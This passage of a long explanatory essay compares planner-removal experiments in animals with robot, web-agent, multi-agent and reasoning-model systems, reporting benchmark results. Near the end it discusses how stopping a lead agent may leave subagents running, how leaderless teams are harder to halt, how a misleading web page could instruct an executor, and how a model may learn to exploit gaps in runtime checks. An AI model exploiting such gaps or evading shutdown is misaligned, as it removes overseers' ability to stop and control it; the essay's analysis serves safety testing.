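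Before training the new high-level controllers, Heess and colleagues ran the low-level ones alone. When they set the ten numbers to zero, the snake swam nearly straight, though snakes from some other training runs swam in circles. Random numbers made the paths more varied, especially when each set lasted for ten time steps instead of one. Random signals sent straight to the joints barely moved the snake. The humanoid typically walked for hundreds of steps before it fell, though these may be simulation time steps rather than footsteps. It fell easily when the random numbers were large.

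The snake swims when it receives no command (an input of zero), while a headless fly mostly stands still. This is likely because every task the snake's low-level controller had practised required the body to keep moving, so it responded to zero, like any other input, by moving. If Heess and colleagues had also trained it to wait, it might have stayed still at zero. Whether an executor moves or stops without its planner can therefore depend on what its designers trained it to do by default, and is weak evidence of how much skill it has.

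Kim and Lee (2025) got a similar result with simulated muscles in *FreeMusco*. Without using recordings of real movement, they trained controllers for a humanoid, an ostrich and an invented character with long arms and short legs, each with 120 muscles. They then removed the goal and gave the low-level controller a new random command at every time step, 33 times a second. The characters moved stably in various directions with different gaits.

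During training, another part of the system learns which commands are feasible for the character's current posture, and Kim and Lee drew the random commands from that range. They had therefore removed the goal but kept a filter on unsuitable commands. The random numbers in the 2016 experiments had no such filter, which may be partly why that humanoid fell more easily. The new humanoid's muscles probably help too, since a version with motors at its joints failed to learn normal walking under the same training. Kim and Lee judged stability by looking at the movements and do not report how many times the humanoid fell.

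They reused the low-level controller much as Heess and colleagues did. A new high-level controller learned to reach targets or follow a path in about half an hour, whereas the original training took about a day.

*Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) concerns a harder kind of reuse, in which a frozen humanoid controller has to do things outside its training, such as clearing hurdles or pushing doors open without grasping them. Changing the joint movements directly can spoil the coordination the controller has learned. Changing the commands it receives avoids this, but it is hard to know which command will have the desired effect. The method combines the two approaches by trying small changes to the joint movements that might help with the task, then calculating which change in the command would make the controller produce roughly those movements. In simulation, over ten runs with different random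 starting points, this completed more of each task than searching over joint movements alone or commands alone.

Biologists have the same reason to activate a descending neuron instead of a leg muscle, since the nerve cord then coordinates the movement. They also have the same difficulty finding the right command. The frozen humanoid controller could already help a body over a hurdle, but testing it with no commands or random ones would probably never have revealed this ability.

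## Robots with a language planner and a separate movement policy

In many robots, the planner now sends the executor commands as sentences, such as "pick up the plate". Researchers can therefore remove the planner and type the commands themselves, or have a different program send them. Heess and colleagues' high-level controller instead steered its simulated body with sets of ten numbers that a person would not understand.

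Suppose someone asks such a robot to put the dishes in the sink. The planner is usually a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. It uses the request and the camera images to produce a subtask, such as "pick up the plate". The executor, a vision-language-action model, takes in that instruction, the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and produces a short burst of motor commands. Once the gripper holds the plate, the planner moves on to "put the plate in the sink". Roboticists call this a hierarchical policy. The planner can also pass down a whole plan or a goal, according to *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026).

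The planner can run slowly because the right subtask rarely changes from one moment to the next, while the executor has to adjust the arm many times a second. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a system, HiRT, in which this division doubled how often the robot could update its movements. Success on tasks in changing scenes rose from 48 to 75 per cent, and success in static scenes stayed about the same. But the planner's guidance can be out of date. If someone takes away a plate the robot is reaching for, the executor may keep reaching for it until the planner runs again.

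### Removing the planner from π0.5

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has run an unusually informative ablation of this kind. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a model (pronounced "pi oh five") in which one network does both jobs. It first writes a subtask as text, then produces the movements to carry it out, one second at a time. In symbols,

π(*a*, *s* | *o*, *g*) = π(*s* | *o*, *g*) · π(*a* | *o*, *s*)

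where *g* is the overall request, *o* is the information from the cameras and joints, *s* is the subtask and *a* is the movements. The first factor on the right is the planner, which gives the probability of each subtask in the current scene. The second is the executor. It does not contain *g*, so the request to put the dishes in the sink can affect the movements only through the choice of subtask.

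The training data included robot demonstrations in which people had labelled every stage with its subtask, sessions in which a person talked a robot through a job one command at a time, and images and text from the web.

Black and colleagues then compared different ways of choosing the subtasks. The robots had to put four dishes in a sink, put an item in a drawer, put clothing in a laundry basket and make a bed. All four tasks were in the training data, but the mock kitchens and bedrooms were new. Each version of the system made about ten attempts at each task, or 40 in all, and scored points for the stages it completed. In the dishes task, it earned one point for each dish it picked up and another for each dish it put in the sink.

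| Subtask labels in training? | What chose the subtasks during the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | π0.5 itself | Best |
| Yes | Nothing: the whole request went to the executor | Second best among the models |
| Yes | An expert human | Below π0.5 itself |
| No | Nothing: the whole request went to the executor | Significantly worse |
| Yes | GPT-4, choosing from a list of common subtasks | Worst |

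Skipping the subtask step reduced the robot's performance relatively little, provided the network had learned to name subtasks during training. Leaving the subtask labels out of training reduced it much more. Black and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the benefit of planning comes from the training itself.

The human planner's surprising result may be because the expert didn't know which commands the executor followed best, whereas π0.5 had learned from sessions in which people commanded a working robot. Those sessions supplied only about 11 per cent of the planning examples from mobile robots, yet performance fell significantly without them. The poor result from GPT-4, which had no training on robot data, means that a bad planner can be worse than none, as a faulty top layer could have been in Brooks's robot.

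### Did the executor learn to plan?

Skipping the subtask step removes much less than decapitation does. The network keeps all the connections it used to name subtasks, and it uses many of them to produce movements. It may therefore still select "pick up the plate" internally without outputting it as text, in which case the experiment removed only the written plan.

A simpler explanation is that labelling subtasks taught the network to recognise plates, or to notice when a grasp had succeeded. Either ability would improve its movements even if it never planned anything. Black and colleagues' scores don't show which explanation is correct.

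Clearing dishes also requires little planning, because the scene shows what remains to be done. A plate on the counter cues the robot to pick it up, and a plate in the gripper cues it to move to the sink. Touch guides a brainless cricket through copulation in a similar way. The drawer task depends more on order, because the robot has to open the drawer before it can put anything inside, but a closed drawer is also a visible cue.

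Black and colleagues removed the step that divides "put the dishes in the sink" into parts, but the executor also still received the request itself. A harder test would ask for something that differs from the usual routine, so that the sequence of steps the scene suggests is wrong.

### Requests that break the routine

In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, as the executor. The planner was a separate network, though both started from the same small vision-language model. It chose a new command every second, or immediately when the user spoke. Most of the available skills, such as picking up one piece of lettuce, took one to three seconds.

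In one of the three tasks, the robot cleared a table. In its training examples, it had always cleared everything, putting dishes in a bin and rubbish in the trash. The experimenters asked it to take only the rubbish, only the dishes or only the yellowish things, and sometimes interrupted with corrections such as "leave it alone". In the other two tasks, robots made sandwiches to order and collected groceries from a shelf.

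Each method had 20 trials per task, and the person scoring them did not know which method was running. The table shows the percentages that Physical Intelligence published in *Teaching Robots to Listen and Think Harder* (2025). Instruction accuracy is the share of commands that fitted both the request and the scene. For π0 alone, which issued no commands, the evaluator judged its apparent intention from its movements. Progress is the share of objects that ended up in the right place.

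| Source of the subtasks | Instruction accuracy, average | Progress: table | Progress: sandwich | Progress: groceries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (π0 alone) | 36% | 61% | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 63% | 56% | 72% |
| Hi Robot's planner | 76% | 77% | 80% | 85% |
| Expert human | 100% | 82% | 92% | 93% |

π0 alone often cleared every object in sight or put almost every ingredient in the sandwich. Physical Intelligence compares this to a person working on "autopilot" who performs a familiar job while forgetting what they meant to do. Some of its 61 per cent progress on the table may be due to this habit, since a robot that clears everything also clears the things the user wanted gone.

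The robot moves more objects when the planner is absent, which resembles release from inhibition, but the mechanism is different. The planner replaces a complicated request with a series of narrow commands that don't mention the objects that should stay on the table, whereas a mantis's gnathal ganglion inhibits a circuit that is already running.

When a human planner made the choices, the executor's behaviour was driven, like a headless fly's walking under laser light. π0 performed almost flawlessly under those commands, so Shi and colleagues conclude that most failures came from poor reasoning rather than poor movement. As the planner, GPT-4o sometimes labelled every object a plate or a spoon, and once told the robot to "pick up bermuda triangle".

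The researchers also tested whether training could replace the planner. They had taught Hi Robot's planner about unusual requests by using another model to generate thousands of plausible conversations for existing demonstrations. When they trained π0 on the same generated requests without a planner, it still tended to clear everything and handled corrections badly.

Training therefore seems to have given π0.5 enough ability for familiar chores, but not to have given π0 enough for exceptions to them. However, the two experiments differ in more than the requests. π0.5 had learned to write subtasks and then skipped that step, while π0 had learned to go straight from the invented requests to movements. A better test would run π0.5 without its subtask step and ask it to put only the plates in the sink. If it left the cups alone, that would be much better evidence of absorbed planning than its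 success with all the dishes.

### Longer tasks and newer planners

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) deliberately puts some planning in the executor. The planner, a separate model, can search the web, divide a job into instructions and determine when each one is complete. The executor can then write short notes about what to do next before it moves. Given "put the plate in the sink", it might write that it should first move the gripper to the left. In one trial, a humanoid robot dropped a water bottle from its right hand, and the executor's next note was to pick it up with the left. Robots made considerably more progress on tasks with several steps when these notes were switched on.

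The executor's notes were not enough for longer jobs. Google DeepMind tested the system on eight such jobs, using two types of robot. One job was to put blocks in a drawer in nine steps. In others, the robot had to remember how a desk was arranged or look up which foods suited someone with a nut allergy. The executor alone, with its notes switched on, made at most 44 per cent progress on any job. With the planner connected, the system often reached nearly 80 per cent.

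Not all of this gap is due to the loss of planning. Some tasks required a web search, and removing the planner also removed web access, just as decapitating a fly removes its eyes as well as its brain.

Replacing the planner avoids this problem. When *Gemini Robotics 1.5* used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, to direct the same executor, 44.5 per cent of subtasks failed, compared with 22 per cent under the specialised planner. Most of the difference came from wrong plans or instructions, which caused 25.5 per cent of subtasks to fail with the general model and 9 per cent with the specialised one. Movement failures were also less common with the specialised planner, at 9 per cent compared with 13 per cent, although the executor was the same. This may be chance, or the specialised planner may have given instructions that were easier to carry out.

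Robots released in 2026 have kept a separate planning step. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), the planner keeps a memory of the task so far and can use extra computation before it chooses a subtask. In π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, the executor can receive an image of the intended result as well as a subtask in words. A person can also temporarily take the planner's place. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization flaws included* describes how someone can coach π0.7 through a new task one instruction at a time, and how engineers can then use those sessions to train a planner that works without the coach.

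### Gibberish, blanks and missing objects

The reliance on habit that Shi and colleagues saw in π0 is easier to study in simulation, where researchers can change the instruction and keep everything else the same. Many use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its test tasks are almost identical to its training tasks, apart from small changes in where the objects start, so a policy can score well by repeating what it has practised.

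Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes in *LIBERO-PRO*. One instruction was to pick up the salad dressing and place it in a basket. When they replaced this instruction with "xxx" or random letters, the arm made nearly the same movements and still reached for the salad dressing. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on empty air, much as headless flies make grooming movements at a missing head.

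These are individual examples, but Zhou and colleagues also measured success over 50 attempts per task. After they moved the objects in one group of tasks, two older policies, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded, while π0.5 succeeded 38 per cent of the time.

In another of their tests, a policy could either put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when a single instruction asked for both in turn. A planner that issued the two familiar instructions one after the other might well have solved the problem.

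In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the instruction given to OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, and it did about as well as before on tasks that involved picking out an object. They then changed the goal, for example by asking for the tomato sauce in a scene where the policy had practised picking up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero because the arm tended to go for the original object.

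Together, these two results show that the policy can find, grasp and carry an object, but the instruction does not determine which object it takes. A blank instruction does no harm because the policy performs the practised movement anyway, which is also why it fails when the instruction specifies something else. A researcher who ran only the blank test might wrongly conclude that the policy robustly understood its task.

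The scene triggers the movements. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the camera images with black frames, success dropped to nearly zero. The skill is also narrow. When they changed the arm's starting position, success fell from 97.1 to 37.2 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT and from 94.2 to 6.6 per cent for π0.

Rewording the instructions reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5 to 26.8 per cent and OpenVLA-OFT's from 97.1 to 81.5 per cent, so the wording affected both policies. Fei and colleagues' claim that models tend to ignore language completely is therefore too strong.

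### Why the scene can replace the instruction

A policy learns to use an instruction only if the instruction helps it predict the right movement. Suppose that in every training example with dirty dishes on the counter, the instruction is to put them in the sink. The policy can then predict the movement from the image alone, so training does not teach it to use the words. *LangForce* (2026) calls this a "vision shortcut".

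Information theory makes the point more precise. Let *H*(*L* | *V*) be the uncertainty that remains about the instruction, *L*, once the scene, *V*, is known. The information that the instruction can add about the correct action, *A*, cannot exceed this uncertainty:

*I*(*A*; *L* | *V*) ≤ *H*(*L* | *V*)

If each scene has only one possible instruction, the right-hand side is zero and the words add no information. If ten instructions are equally likely in a scene, the right-hand side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a policy that ignores the words should succeed only about one time in ten.

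LIBERO contains both kinds of task. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share the same scene but have different goals, so the robot can only tell which goal is right from the instruction. In LIBERO-Spatial, all ten tasks have the same goal and differ only in where the objects start. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports tests in which researchers replaced every instruction with a phrase such as "do something". A modified version of π0 still succeeded on 96.2 per cent of attempts in the object tasks, 79 per cent in LIBERO-Spatial and 69.4 per cent in the long tasks, but only 5.4 per cent in LIBERO-Goal.

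*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a larger experiment, with 21,350 simulated attempts, on what such a policy does without a usable goal. As the instructions in LIBERO-Goal became less readable, OpenVLA-OFT settled on a default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. It completed the requested task only when that task was the default.

Fei and colleagues report that when they left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT's success dropped significantly only on the long tasks. This is puzzling because the scene in LIBERO-Goal doesn't identify the goal, so success should have dropped sharply there too.

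The newer π0.5 depends more on the words than OpenVLA-OFT does. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* found that, when the instructions were unreadable, π0.5 still succeeded on 62 to 72 per cent of attempts in the object tasks, compared with 97 to 100 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT. The lower score is in one respect the better result, because success without a readable instruction shows that the instruction was not controlling the robot.

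π0.5 did much better at following instructions in a test outside LIBERO. Black and colleagues put five objects in front of the robot and told it to move one, which they had placed further away than the others. A policy that could not interpret the command should have chosen correctly about 20 per cent of the time. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the robot chose correctly 86 per cent of the time with familiar types of object and 94 per cent with unfamiliar ones. Vision-language-action models can therefore learn to follow the words, and the habit seen in LIBERO probably owes much to training in which the words were rarely needed.

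Engineers can also discourage the shortcut during training. *LangForce* trains the network not to infer the instruction too confidently from the image alone, so it has to use the words to resolve the ambiguity. This improved performance on LIBERO-Goal, where the words matter most.

Another approach is to let a model that reasons in writing control the robot directly. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) tested one such model on LIBERO with different amounts of reasoning. It succeeded on 74.4 per cent of attempts at a very high reasoning setting and 21.9 per cent at a low one. On the long tasks, success fell from 53.2 to 2.5 per cent. Reducing the reasoning lowered success far more than skipping the subtask step did in π0.5. But this model has no separate executor trained to turn a subtask into movements, so with less reasoning it may have been worse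 at working out how to move the arm as well as what to do next.

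## Software agents with a planner and an executor

A software agent acts through tool calls instead of motors. Suppose someone asks one to follow the top contributor to a project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The planner writes two steps: open the list of contributors, then find the top one and follow them. The executor receives the first step, reads the web page's code and produces a command to click a particular link. Ordinary software clicks the link and sends back the new page, and the executor chooses its next action.

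The planner and the executor are often the same language model. Developers use one prompt to get a plan and another to get the next action, and sometimes they train a separate copy for each job. An executor of this kind may write a good plan if prompted for one, whereas a fly's nerve cord cannot take over the brain's work. Deleting the planner may therefore remove very little of the system's ability to plan.

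The planner's reading of a screen does not always override the executor's. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), both components receive an image of the same screen. If their readings conflict, the system treats neither as correct, reports the conflict to both and prompts them to check the image again.

### Web tasks with and without a planner

In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how much a planner contributes by testing agents on 165 tasks on websites that included a shop, a map and a discussion forum. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent completed the whole task. The planner and the executor were both versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with downloadable weights. The untrained versions had only a prompt. The trained executor had learned from about 2,000 examples of web tasks, roughly half of them generated by other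 models.

| Planner | Success with untrained executor | Success with trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 37.0% |
| Untrained | 14.2% | 23.6% |
| Trained on 1,113 plans | 22.4% | 20.6% |
| Trained on thousands more plans | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| As above, but rewrites the plan after every action | 44.2% | 53.9% |

The untrained planner helped the untrained executor a little, but it cut the trained executor's success by more than a third. Erdogan and colleagues think its plans did not suit these particular websites and confused an executor that had already learned to use them. GPT-4 had a similar effect when it chose subtasks for the household robot model π0.5. The web planner's first round of training did not solve the problem, because the planner learned its 1,113 examples too closely and did badly on new tasks. Training it on thousands of extra plans from another model made it useful.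 The best version, in which both parts also reasoned in writing before they answered, succeeded on 57.6 per cent of tasks.

The trained executor in the first row of the table had learned to do whole tasks without a plan, by alternating between reasoning about the task and acting, so it presumably did its own planning as it went. Its result of 37 per cent therefore does not show what happens when someone removes the planner from a finished agent. An executor that had always received plans might do much worse without one.

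The column for the untrained executor is closer to experiments in which biologists send commands into a headless fly. The same executor's success rate rose from 9.9 to 44.2 per cent when it received good, up-to-date plans. It could already perform most of the individual actions, so testing it without a planner would have badly underestimated its abilities.

However, a planner that rewrites the plan after every action reads each new page and can in effect choose the next action, which leaves the executor little to decide. The plan also serves as a memory, because once the agent has found the name of the top contributor, the planner can write that name into the remaining steps. Removing this planner would therefore deprive the agent of its record of what it has found, as well as its plan.

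### Following a plan for a long time

An agent with a perfect plan can still fail by carrying out a step incorrectly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured these execution errors separately by giving language models a task that required no planning. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the researchers supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Since the researchers had provided both the plan, as the sequence of words, and all the knowledge needed, in the dictionary, any mistake was an execution error.

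Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal on long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The probability of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. To find the length *H* that the model completes half the time, set *p*ᴴ = 0.5 and take logarithms:

*H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

*H* is about 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and about 693 at 99.9 per cent. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, but the model could complete tasks ten times as long.

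The formula assumes that the model never recovers from an error. If an agent with 99 per cent accuracy noticed and repaired half its mistakes, its effective accuracy would be 99.5 per cent and *H* would double to about 138 steps. Programming agents often have a chance to do this because they can run their code and see whether it works.

The models that Sinha and colleagues tested without written reasoning did worse than a constant error rate would predict. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent success within 15 turns. According to the formula, a model with constant accuracy would fall that fast only if it got no more than about 95.5 per cent of steps right, so Qwen3-32B must have become less accurate as it went on.

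This may be because long conversations are harder to process, or because a model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the record of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers were wrong. Even when the record was entirely correct, accuracy was lower on the hundredth turn than on the first, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. Length had much less effect on very large models, but they still made more mistakes when the record contained their earlier mistakes.

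Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a language model's tendency to make more errors when its context already contains its own errors. A model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error. Deleting the earlier turns reduced the effect, and the Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show it. An executor's performance can therefore depend on its record of earlier turns as well as its skill. If an engineer disconnects the planner halfway through a job that is going badly, the executor may do worse than it would from a clean start.

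Models that reason in writing could also follow much longer lists in a single turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, another model from 2025. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made roughly one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps.

Adding up numbers is much simpler than most of an agent's work. It has one correct sequence of steps, while a web task may have several, and real tasks differ in how easily an agent can undo a mistake. Sinha and colleagues accept that long tasks require more than the ability to do well on their test. Their result still matters when removing a planner, because an agent that starts well and fails after fifty steps may have had a good plan.

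### Teams with and without a lead agent

Many agents work in teams, where the planner is a lead agent that divides the job among subagents. *InconLens* (2026) describes the lead as also monitoring progress and deciding whether to continue, change strategy or stop. According to *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), the subagents are "non-proactive" and run only when the lead assigns them something. If someone deleted the lead before it had assigned any work, the subagents would probably do nothing, much as a headless fly mostly stands still.

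Researchers have instead built teams of agents that never had a lead. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared task list and log of findings. Any agent can claim a task, add one or report a result. The researchers compared this system with a single agent and with the lead-and-subagent teams built into Codex and Claude Code, the programming tools of OpenAI and Anthropic. The table gives average success on two sets of long programming tasks.

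| Tasks and model | One agent | Lead with subagents | Two agents, no lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6-Astra | 71.7% | 71.7% | 85.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1, GPT-6-Astra | 88.3% | 90.0% | 98.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.7% | 50.0% | 88.3% |

The team without a lead did best in all four comparisons. But each set contained only ten tasks, which Mao and colleagues chose because they took a long time, and results varied considerably between runs. A lead might be less of a handicap on other work.

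Part of the handicap was the time the lead spent waiting for subagents, which came to 73 per cent of Claude Code's lead's time when the task was to build a retro games console. Four agents without a lead spent 2 per cent of their time waiting and finished five and a half times faster. Agents without a lead can also avoid duplicating work. In a task about designing an optical device, two agents began adjusting the same measurements. One found the other's claim in the shared log, stopped its search and went back to a different part of the design.

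These teams have no lead, but they still plan. The first agent to start claims part of the job and lists other parts for its peers. If it stops before dividing the job, the next agent does so. Every agent can then add tasks, so the whole team shares the planner's work.

The agents without a lead also had more information, because each could see what the others were doing. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that most comparisons of team designs cannot separate the effect of the design from the effect of a change in what the agents know. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues hid which agent was working on what, and two agents then took longer than one, which suggests that the information was important.

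In other comparisons, teams without a lead do not consistently score higher than teams with one. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave single agents and several kinds of team the same tools and similar amounts of computation. On financial analysis, the average score was 34.9 per cent for a single agent, 63.1 per cent for a team with a lead and 60.9 per cent for a team of equals that discussed the problem. On planning tasks from the game *Minecraft*, the single agent scored 56.8 per cent, the team with a lead 28.2 per cent and the team of equals 33.2 per cent. Agents that worked separately, with no lead and no discussion, scored 17 per cent.

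The *Minecraft* tasks show how a planner can make an easy job harder. To make a wall, one agent looked up the recipe, put the materials in place and crafted it. In the team with a lead, the lead assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to do the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the materials.

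Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of separate agents and 4.4-fold in teams with a lead, which could check results before combining them. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the increase in failed tasks. Measured by failed tasks, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept the same model and five agents and changed only how the team organised its work. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the team scored 21.7 per cent with a central controller and 95.3 per cent without one. On competition mathematics, it scored 61.9 per cent with a central controller and 48.1 per cent without one. In five of the six settings they tested, some intermediate arrangement did better than both.

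The large difference in puzzle scores may have had little to do with how the teams were controlled. In the intermediate arrangements, a separate coordinator first divided each question into parts. When it sent nearly all the parts to the centrally controlled team, that team's score rose from 21.7 to 75 per cent, so the controller had apparently handled undivided questions badly. The coordinator is itself a planner, so the best intermediate arrangements still had one.

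### Control outside the model

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) divides agents at a different point, between the language model, which produces text, and the runtime, the ordinary software that turns this text into actions. The runtime typically also stores the agent's memory, enforces its permissions and determines when it should retry or stop. The title refers to Descartes' division between mind and body, but the paper makes no claim about machine minds.

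The planner and the executor can both run on a language model, which produces text only when other software calls it. An agent therefore keeps going partly because a loop in the runtime keeps calling the model. If an engineer deletes the planner's prompt but leaves the loop running, the executor will keep receiving requests for its next action. To predict whether the agent will stop, the engineer has to check the loop as well as the model.

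*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* contrasts this arrangement with animal brains, in which prediction developed as a way to improve the control of movement. Neurons in the spinal cord have their own internal states and ways of learning. Language models first learn to predict text, and developers add control afterwards. The model and the runtime can exchange information only as text or structured data. If the model is uncertain whether a click worked, the runtime cannot detect this unless the model's output includes it.

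This makes agents sensitive to details of the runtime. A different prompt layout, memory format or tool description can change an agent's behaviour on the same task. Poor tools can also hide what a model can do, and the paper warns that a seemingly trivial repair may then reveal a large increase in ability. The female fly's unused song circuit is a hidden ability of this kind. The untrained web executor is an example in software, although it needed a trained planner, which is not a trivial repair.

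Control is also moving from the runtime into the model. Developers increasingly train models on the results of the models' own tool use, which teaches them when to stop, which tool to choose and how to recover from an error. According to the paper, this will probably continue unless someone deliberately resists it. Removing the planning module from such an agent would therefore remove less of its control than it did in earlier agents.

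### Whether the parts add up to an agent

An agent needs a goal, some knowledge of its situation, and ways to plan and act. Separate systems can supply these. A chess program will suggest the best move for either side, so it can plan without preferring one player to win. In a software agent, the goal may be a sentence in a file. If someone deletes the planner, the file remains, and another part of the system that reads it may start working towards the same goal.

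Planning and wanting are separate in a chess program, but they might not be in a very capable general planner. Such a planner might acquire aims of its own during training, and these could influence the plans it writes for people.

The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* argues that engineers probably cannot build a robust agent by connecting modules for perception, planning and action. It draws an analogy with computer vision, where researchers spent decades developing separate methods for finding edges, judging shape from shading and tracking motion, hoping to combine them into a system that could see. The results were brittle and did not generalise. The essay argues that agency will probably be harder still, because animals pursue goals over long periods and balance competing ones.

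The web experiments partly support this view. An untrained planner paired with a trained executor performed worse than the trained executor alone, but the pair did much better once Erdogan and colleagues had trained the planner on enough suitable plans. Combining modules does not automatically produce a capable agent, but developers can train them to work together.

Some of the essay's examples are out of date. It says nobody could trust a language-model agent to submit a grant proposal through the US National Institutes of Health website. By 2025 a version of Plan-and-Act completed 81 per cent of the tasks in WebVoyager, a test on real websites, and agents have improved greatly since. One of Mao and colleagues' GPT-6-Astra agents built the processor, graphics and sound for the retro games console in 27 minutes. The essay also mentions running a laboratory, and agents can now do much of the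 computer work in that job.

The essay's point about competing goals holds up better. The essay opens with a mouse that raids a pantry day after day and has to weigh hunger against danger without anyone setting it a task. The web and programming agents each received one goal from a person and stopped when they had met it or run out of time. Their success is strong evidence that assembled parts can carry out long tasks, but it provides little evidence about whether such an agent could manage its own conflicting goals for months.

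### What can keep running after the planner stops

*Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) notes that central control creates a single point of failure but also gives people a clear place to intervene. Stopping the lead agent prevents it from assigning new work but does not necessarily stop work already under way.

According to Anthropic's documentation, cited by Mao and colleagues, Claude Code by default lets its lead agent wait idly for up to 600 seconds while background subagents can keep working. It then terminates any unfinished subagents and exits. In the DeepSWE experiment, this limit contributed to many of the failures of Claude Code's teams, because the lead was still holding back the final version of the code when the program cut off its subagents.

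That rule applies to a lead that is waiting. It doesn't cover what happens to the subagents if the lead crashes or a person stops it, which could differ between tools. Anyone who relies on stopping the lead should test both cases, including whether commands that a subagent has already started keep running.

A team of agents without a lead is harder to stop because of how it is designed. In Mao and colleagues' system, if an agent stops before finishing a task, any other agent that needs the result can build it and reuse whatever the first one shared. This is useful when an agent fails by accident, but it means that a person who wants to halt the project has to stop every agent.

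An executor that does nothing without its planner may still be able to do harm if it receives an instruction, which could come from another program, a person or a misleading passage on a web page. Safety testers should therefore supply the missing commands, as biologists do with headless flies. They should give the executor a competent plan, then ask it to write its own, and repeat both tests with better tools.

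Removing a lead that checks its subagents' work may also let through mistakes that it would have caught. An executor that is 99 per cent accurate at each step and cannot recover from errors would fail almost two-thirds of hundred-step tasks. Its failure at long tasks offers only limited protection, because it could still delete an important file in one step.

Removing the executor's access to its tools is safer than only stopping the planner, because the runtime can enforce the restriction no matter which part of the system writes the next plan. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* lists such outside control among the main advantages of current agents. It also warns that these controls cannot replace making the model itself safe, since a model trained to achieve results may learn to exploit gaps in the runtime's checks.

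## Language models without written reasoning or a separate planning module

The executor in a software agent can often write its own plan because it runs on the same kind of language model as the planner. Removing the ability to plan from the model itself is harder, because it has no separate planning module to remove. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it uses the same network for every token, whether the text is a plan or a poem.

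"Removing the planner" can mean several things. Researchers have stopped models from writing out their reasoning, suppressed a planned word inside the network, and deleted some of the network's layers. They have also rebuilt a small network without the module meant for planning.

### Skipping the thinking stage

In its thinking stage, a reasoning model tries different approaches, checks them and backtracks. It then writes a solution for the user. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) skipped the thinking stage by filling it with a single sentence, in which they stated that the thinking was finished. The model continued from there with its solution.

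The experiments mainly used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. On two sets of theorem-proving problems, it did about as well without the thinking stage as with it, while writing less than a third as many tokens. On competition mathematics and programming, it generally did worse without that stage when it had only one attempt at each problem.

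With more attempts, the difference shrank. Ma and colleagues measured this with pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 20 per cent of the time would have an 83 per cent chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. At the largest number of attempts tested on each set of problems, the model without the thinking stage had caught up. Repeated attempts are useful in theorem proving, where software can pick out a correct proof, but much less useful when nobody can tell which answer is right.

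The paper compares the model with and without the thinking stage at equal token limits. On problems from the AMC 2023 mathematics competition, with a limit of 700 tokens, the model scored 51.3 per cent without the thinking stage and 28.9 per cent with it. However, a model that reached the limit had to give its final answer immediately, even if it was still thinking, so at 700 tokens the thinking version was probably often guessing partway through a search. With around 3,500 tokens, the thinking version did better on single attempts. A short solution works better than an unfinished search when tokens are limited, but the search still helps when the model has enough tokens to finish it.

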